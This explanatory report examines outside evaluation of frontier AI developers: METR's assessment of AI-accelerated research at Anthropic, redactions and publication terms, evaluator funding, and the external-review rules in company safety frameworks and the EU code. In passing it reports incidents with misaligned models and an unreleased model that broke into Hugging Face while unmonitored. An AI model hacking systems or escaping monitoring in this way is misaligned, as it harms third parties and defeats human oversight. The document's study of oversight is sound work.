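Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two for October 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They relied on the index and on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. The figure covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. It may overstate progress on messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

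### How much of the speed came from AI

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress had doubled, the 80% estimate would mean that Anthropic would have advanced at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

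The evidence from staff was mixed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, in keeping with its doubts about Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 staff.

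A twelvefold speed-up for individuals doesn't contradict a doubling for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two could fit together. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument starts from the idea that a model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose compute and better methods each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old pace, better methods must supply the rest:

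(2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3 times their old rate

Researchers also need computing power to test new methods, so faster typing and coding don't speed up discovery by the same factor. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

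Ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match is weak support for either number, because the ten depends heavily on the assumption that discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling discovery would take about five times the labour if the power were 0.7 and about 39 times if it were 0.3.

A more serious challenge concerns the cause of the change in slope. After METR published, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the rate of progress of OpenAI's models had roughly doubled in 2024. This happened around the introduction of reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents weren't good enough to explain that change. The rate for Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic might have received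 the same one-time benefit from reasoning training later than OpenAI.

This would help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included every developer's models, since OpenAI's faster progress would already have raised the earlier trend. METR also considered two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress and that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

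METR agrees with nostalgebraist that factors other than AI were important in late 2025, but they differ about what was sustaining the pace a year later. The slope of the index can't settle this, because either a one-time change in training or a steady contribution from AI could produce a steeper straight line. According to Cotra, the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause. Further acceleration without a matching change in training methods or compute would count against nostalgebraist's explanation.

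METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

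### The August Risk Report and the factor of two

Anthropic published its own assessment of automated research on August 14, two days after METR started work. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a 186-page document covering February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

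With those tests exhausted, the pace of research had become more important to Anthropic's case. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
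2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The public Risk Report acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read Anthropic's private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

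Brinsa reports that, by METR's reckoning, one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was clearly below the threshold, when its staff considered it plausible that the company had already crossed it.

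On November 5, METR published both its assessment of acceleration and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

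METR can hold both views because the threshold measures the pace of progress, and a company could move at double speed for some time before any of its models could cause a catastrophe. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. In its review of the February report, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger of acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic addressed acceleration in August, so the two now disagreed about whether the pace had doubled.

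Cotra goes further than METR's official review and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling. If AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures fall slightly short, because causing 80% of the increase in a doubling gives AI a factor of 1.8. The first condition is also hard to check, because someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much. METR thinks the steeper trend after October 2025 probably began mostly for other reasons. If so, some of that faster rate might belong in the baseline, which would put Anthropic further below the threshold.

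The private version made this dispute possible. METR also reviewed the same Risk Report's section on misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls that review relatively lightweight because the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find a weak argument but is unlikely to find a number that the company left out.

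### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic disputed little of METR's assessment in public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Brinsa also reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

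Anthropic had already changed its public wording. In August, it wrote that the acceleration had not reached a factor of two. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra reports that Anthropic stated in its early November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement is much closer to METR's view than the August one. But it came out in the same week as METR's assessment, so it may reflect newer data from Anthropic, its lawyers' caution about what investors should know, or its discussions with METR.

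There is no public sign that METR's finding changed the threshold decision or led Anthropic to add safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the following week. Chan and Huamani describe METR's remit as determining whether progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had not tried to decide whether the release should go ahead.

Anthropic had reasons to slow down before METR reported. On September 12, while the assessment was under way, chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve models more slowly. Later that month, Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Outsiders can use METR's finding that progress had doubled as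 a baseline for judging whether such a slowdown is real, although a later evaluator would need similar access to make the comparison.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

In the same essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

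On October 15, two weeks before METR finished its assessment of acceleration, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, a place to work and access to internal tools. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

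Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator with deep access can examine that material and publish conclusions about the risk. Anthropic adds that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong, and should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it.

Timing is another reason for evaluators to work inside a company. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint starts after most of the development is over. By then the company's researchers may have used the model for weeks to write code and run experiments for its successor. Any risk from that internal use begins before an ordinary pre-release test, and delaying the launch would not remove it. Outside testers may never see a model that the company doesn't release.

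The 2026 attack on Hugging Face made this concern more urgent. METR investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in what it calls the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident. Such an investigation can only explain a failure afterward, but an evaluator who can already see how a company uses its agents might notice a problem earlier.

The eleven-week assessment supports giving evaluators deeper access, but its results were slow to come out. Its most useful evidence came from unreleased models, training records and a private report, none of which METR could have obtained by testing a finished model. METR's judgement about the models of July 15 came out sixteen weeks after that date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier rate, it made about as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in thirty-two. Evaluators with standing access should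 be able to work faster, since they won't have to request each set of records from scratch, but they would still need permission to publish quickly.

### Access without published evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, raises the main objection, which is that a company can let evaluators see a great deal while the public learns very little. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

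METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

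METR reports that much of the missing evidence also had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine them. This makes the redactions matter more, because an outside expert who saw the same records might reach a different conclusion. Readers have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty, and METR itself thinks they have to rely on that judgement more than is ideal.

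In September, Cotra had argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn enough about one another's safety work to copy it, and independent scientists could help set standards for the industry. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, because nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if only the verdict is published. Cotra thought METR had come close to this level of openness in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment was much less open. Although Cotra works for METR, she had to form her own view from the redacted version.

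Anthropic's justification for the redactions is stronger than it would be for most safety tests, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same and so add to the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material was dangerous to publish rather than just commercially valuable. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but proposes that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Lawmakers or their technical advisers could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to other developers.

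## The contracts and funding of outside evaluators

Evaluators usually sign an agreement before they test an unreleased model or read internal records, and its terms partly determine what the public learns from their work. Anthropic, for example, could redact METR's evidence because METR had accepted that condition in exchange for access. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its own agreements in a post describing its three forms of external assessment.

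### What OpenAI's contracts let evaluators publish

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative". They seem to come from at least two agreements, because some refer to a "Supplier" and others to a "Researcher". The Supplier wording lets evaluators use their results for research, academic publication and education, provided the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. Evaluators must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it.

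Confidential information includes anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, techniques or research while doing the work. It also includes the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own results, which the contract calls "Supplier Work Product". The contract lets evaluators publish their results if they disclose no confidential information. On a literal reading, the results are themselves confidential, so in practice evaluators need OpenAI's permission to publish them.

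The outputs of unreleased models are also confidential, as is anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. OpenAI counts a model as non-public if the general public doesn't yet have it on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. A launch can therefore lift the restriction, but the definition applies separately to each version and snapshot. If an evaluator tests one snapshot in July and OpenAI launches a later one in August, the July results appear to stay confidential because the public never got that snapshot. The same goes for results from a helpful-only version, which often provides the best evidence about dangerous abilities.

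| What the evaluator wants to publish | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the version the public can use | Needs written approval | Free to publish in noncommercial research |
| Results from an unreleased snapshot or helpful-only version | Needs written approval | Needs written approval until confidentiality lapses |
| Technical details that OpenAI shared | Needs written permission | Needs written approval until confidentiality lapses |

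Under the Researcher wording, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time in this field, where OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than one. The wording also permits disclosures required by law or a court order, though the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

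The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't restrict its reasons for refusing. In the post, OpenAI describes a narrower review, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It names three reports published after such a review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo's on the older model o1. These examples show that evaluators sometimes get permission to publish, but not how often OpenAI refuses or what it asks them to remove.

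### How METR's terms changed

Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes METR's August 2025 report as unusually open about its non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's legal review. Sato, who works at METR, later listed material that METR had left out of the report, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, the exact wording of a checklist of assurances, and background on the interim report METR had sent OpenAI. According to Sato, none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

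METR's terms in 2026 varied by company and project:

| Publication | Developer's power over the text | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report (May) | Anthropic could veto publication | Anthropic let these criticisms through | That METR could have published harsher ones |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | The conclusions are METR's own, if its account of the review is accurate | That OpenAI would have let through a more alarming conclusion |
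| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (November) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether the findings depend heavily on hidden evidence | Whether the hidden evidence supports them |

In the May review, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the Risk Report.

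If developers can veto publication, the published reviews can give too favourable a picture of the industry even when each one is honest. For example, if evaluators complete 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and developers quietly block half of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 90 reviews, of which ten, or 11%, are unfavourable. Readers couldn't detect this effect from any single review.

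For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text for secrets but leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But its main conclusion, that Sol was below the Critical threshold, relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still private, OpenAI had the legal right to block publication of that conclusion, and METR had only the informal understanding to prevent this.

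On October 14, METR published a statement of its approach to transparency. METR cites that statement for its right, in the November assessment, to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The same terms covered METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

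If an evaluator has the right to report important redactions and mentions none, readers have some reason to think there were none. This holds only for important redactions, as the pilot with four companies shows. METR acknowledges that it removed some interesting details that supported the pilot report's key claims, without explicitly noting the removals. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a company's redactions.

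OpenAI's terms fall between two sets of Anthropic's, so the table is not a simple record of progress. But the two Anthropic rows can be compared directly, and they show a clear improvement. In six months, METR went from working under a veto to working under redactions it could disclose. Even with better terms, METR ended up publishing a smaller share of what it knew. Anthropic redacted nothing in May but most of the best evidence in November, probably because METR saw far more sensitive material the second time.

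EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings from the METR team that now works in its offices.

Other evaluators' reports often give readers less information. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes a standard set of facts that every report should include: the evaluation's scope and methods, the evaluator's identity, the resources and access it had, how it protected the integrity of the process, and how the work was open to review. A developer could add these facts to an ordinary system card. Readers could then tell whether a report contains no criticism because the evaluator found nothing to criticise or because it needed permission to do so.

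### Why developers check drafts

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication. Evaluators may not know which technical details a competitor would find useful, and a developer that couldn't check for them would probably share less. METR considers such checks "very reasonable" for this reason. It also supports trying different kinds of evaluation before anyone sets up formal oversight, because formality would make companies slower to experiment.

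A developer can also catch mistakes in a draft, such as a wrong checkpoint or a misread internal score. In the pilot, METR sent the companies its draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. This suggests developers can correct errors without having a veto over publication.

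Evaluators also have a duty to protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts its non-public information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

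None of this justifies giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions. A developer can protect a secret by removing the sentence that contains it, and the evaluator can then say what kind of evidence is missing. Review for "factual accuracy" is harder to limit. OpenAI would be right to correct the name of a checkpoint, but whether 11 hours is an accurate time horizon for Sol is a scientific dispute. A company that must approve publication could win that dispute by withholding permission. A fair compromise would let the developer remove secrets, comment on everything else and publish its own reply.

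Hiding evidence is also more harmful in AI testing than in established kinds of audit such as accounting. People who never see a company's books can still use an accountant's verdict, because accountants check standard claims by agreed methods. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

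### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline the money. It says that no payment depends on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a firm that earns much of its income from OpenAI still has a reason to want the next contract.

METR relies on donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

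METR accepts large amounts of free model use, which it discloses. The cash value of this use is probably a minor part of METR's dependence on developers. If each attempt cost $85, as a full run of AISI's simulated network attack did, six attempts at each of METR's 228 tasks would cost about $116,000, which METR could afford. But an evaluator can't buy access to an unreleased model without its developer's consent.

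Epoch AI takes work from developers. Its website lists several engagements with OpenAI, including developing and later auditing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and others with Google DeepMind. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. In the dispute over Mythos Preview, Epoch AI placed Anthropic's model further ahead of the trend than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a finding that went against a client's commercial interest. One case can't show that payment never affects findings, but without the published list, readers could not have known that OpenAI was a client.

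Donations have a different weakness in that they can stop. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies methods for keeping AI systems under control. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. These figures may overstate the drop, since a charity can record a multi-year grant in the year it receives it. But Redwood's assets also fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, leaving enough for a little over two more years at the 2024 rate of spending. Redwood remains active, and in October 2026 one of its employees and one from METR reported on a three-week test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

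An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. It compares the present situation to the collapse of the energy company Enron, and argues that oversight fails when the overseer depends financially on the company it checks. An evaluator paid from the fund would no longer depend on one developer for its next job. It would still depend on the industry as a whole, so the fund would need managers the companies couldn't easily replace.

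### What 75 system cards reveal about funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. It mapped 519 evaluations and classed 68% as internal to the developer, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

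The same outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding for outside evaluation came mainly from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than they would expect if it were allocated by chance.

The comparison shows that many evaluators could lose funding at once if a few funders changed their priorities, but it doesn't show that funders influence findings. Funders choose fields they care about, so funding in almost any specialised field would probably look more concentrated than chance would produce.

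The study also depends on what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits tests that no system card mentions and grants that nobody made public. The 68% is a share of cited evaluations, not of effort or influence, so a quick benchmark and an investigation lasting several weeks can each count once. The real share of internal testing could be higher or lower.

The researchers call for more disclosure and a wider range of funders. Disclosure would be easier, because a developer could state in the system card whether it paid each outside evaluator and whether it approved the evaluator's text.

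### Ties to the companies and to effective altruism

Disputes over evaluators' independence became more heated after METR investigated the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety and benchmarking groups are too close to the top AI companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members consider catastrophic risk from AI an urgent problem.

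The critics point out that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict it can't remove.

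AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier laboratory are well suited to judge what its models can do. That experience is useful, since an evaluator who has never trained a large model could easily fail to notice that an elicitation method is weak. But someone who hopes to work at a company one day, or has friends there, may hesitate to criticize it harshly even if nobody pays them.

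Evaluators would be likely to understate the risks if they were too friendly with the companies, and to overstate them if they shared effective altruists' worries about AI. METR's record doesn't fit either pattern neatly. It has accepted Anthropic's low estimates of risk but criticised the reports that supported them. A handful of reviews is too few to rule out a bias in either direction.

A shared outlook may affect evaluators' choice of tests more than it affects the results they report. METR's stated mission emphasizes the danger that humanity could lose control of AI systems, so it naturally spends less effort on other harms. Curi quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who complains that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often models introduce security flaws into software or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen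 evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism, but the gaps he describes matter to anyone who uses the models.

New evaluators could bring in people and funders with different priorities. Besides established contractors, Curi mentions a former Trump adviser's call for the programmer John Carmack to step in, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Rival laboratories would have the skill to find faults and no reason to play them down, but they would have an obvious reason to exaggerate them. Each developer would also have to reveal its secrets to a competitor.

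Even with broader funding and a wider choice of evaluators, developers would still control access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer. It did the other three without any company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba with weights that anyone could download. The developer of an unreleased closed model chooses who tests it and can leave out an evaluator it has used before, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

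## What company policies, the EU code and US law require

The main rules on external testing are the companies' own safety frameworks, the European Union's code of practice, and a mix of state laws and federal orders in the United States. How tightly each binds a developer depends on whether it requires outside testing, who picks the testers, whether the developer has to respond to their findings, and whether anyone can stop a release.

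To compare the rules, suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The developer says the model is below its upper biology threshold because the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. An outside panel tests a helpful-only version and concludes that the model can replace them.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

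| Policy | Operative words on outside input | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Outside evaluation of capabilities "when available and feasible" | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names |
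| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also makes outside evaluators optional and leaves the company's governance bodies to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic requires outside review in one situation, when it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an outside finding that it has doesn't trigger a review if Anthropic disagrees. The biology panel couldn't trigger a review, because the condition concerns only AI research. The rule may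 soon apply for the first time, because Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to meet the research threshold.

In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers, their superiors and the organisation they work for may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the reviewers nor their superiors may be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. These are the strictest published rules on choosing reviewers in the three companies' policies described here. However, the trust can agree to a private review, which the public might never see.

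The timing weakens the review further. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and decide on any release that depends on it before sending it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive the report within a week after that and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive up to 37 days after the board got the report. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's own. It lets reviewers publish any concern that doesn't reveal confidential information, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, but doesn't commit to replying.

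People outside management have a veto in one case. If Anthropic justifies a decision to go ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models already create similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. In other cases, the two executives could reject the biology panel's evidence and release the model.

Even accepting the finding would commit Anthropic to fairly little. It would apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Developers would make a strong argument that their models won't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and third parties would judge whether the argument is adequate. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations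 on its own because, it argues, a careful developer that paused might fall behind careless ones.

The same finding would have a heavier consequence at OpenAI. It would put the model at Critical in biology, and the company would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A dispute over the threshold therefore matters more at OpenAI, and its executives have a stronger reason to resist the panel's conclusion.

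OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinion but doesn't have to. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which can't "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, which could stop the release, but the framework gives an outside panel no right to appeal to either.

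The public might not hear of the disagreement either. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for releasing a model and any other context that was "decisive", but a finding it considered and rejected would arguably not qualify. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

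### Frameworks under revision

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, and on September 1 it placed Astra at Critical for hacking, apparently under the old version.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which takes about 20% more computing. A higher capability estimate can therefore require a developer to use more computing, which is a good reason to have someone without a stake in the result check the estimate.

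In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should get time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give software makers such a delay, and it makes sense for a jailbreak, which criminals could copy as soon as it was public. It makes less sense for the biology panel's finding. The developer can add safeguards, but they don't correct a false statement about capability, and delaying publication leaves that statement uncorrected for longer.

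Discretion of this kind was common across the industry when SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compared company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

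Governance had the largest gap between common and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best provision on each point would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

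These percentages measure what the documents promise, but a developer might invite several panels despite a thin policy, or ignore them despite a detailed one. The benchmark is also demanding for a young field. But the paper's criticism of the wording doesn't depend on the scores, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise if it said only that it "may" do something.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and strengthened the trust's role in April, which answers part of the criticism about independent oversight. OpenAI's May 2026 document still uses the word "may". Stelling and colleagues had found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic's rewrite added regular Risk Reports and a process for reviewing them, but it dropped the commitment to keep its own models' risks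 at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic did explain why it dropped that commitment.

### The EU code makes outside evaluation the default

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe risks with effects across society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers that don't sign it must satisfy the Act by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

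Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer's own tests aren't enough. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless one of two exemptions applies:

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer can show that the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through a full assessment.
- **No qualified evaluator.** The developer looked early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

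The exemption for similarly safe models is easier to misuse than the other, because it depends on the kind of capability claim that outsiders are supposed to check. In the invented case, the developer could have argued that its model was no more capable in biology than its predecessor. If its tests had failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the low scores would have supported that argument, and the panel might never have been invited. The developer has to justify the exemption to the AI Office, which can question it, but the office sees the developer's evidence first.

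Under the EU code, the developer chooses its evaluators. They need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer must explain its choice using these criteria. The code also requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, but it has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule on housemates.

Evaluators are also entitled to adequate access, information and time. What is adequate depends on the risk and the testing method. Adequate access can include a version of the model with few safeguards, its chain of thought, next-word probabilities and internal activity, but the code lets developers take account of the security risks of deeper access. The firmest figure for time is the 20 business days discussed earlier. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without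 permission, a guarantee UK AISI had wanted.

Outside scrutiny is meant to continue after release. METR's (2025) template, which companies can adapt for their frameworks under the EU code, includes independent external assessors in its section on monitoring models already on the market.

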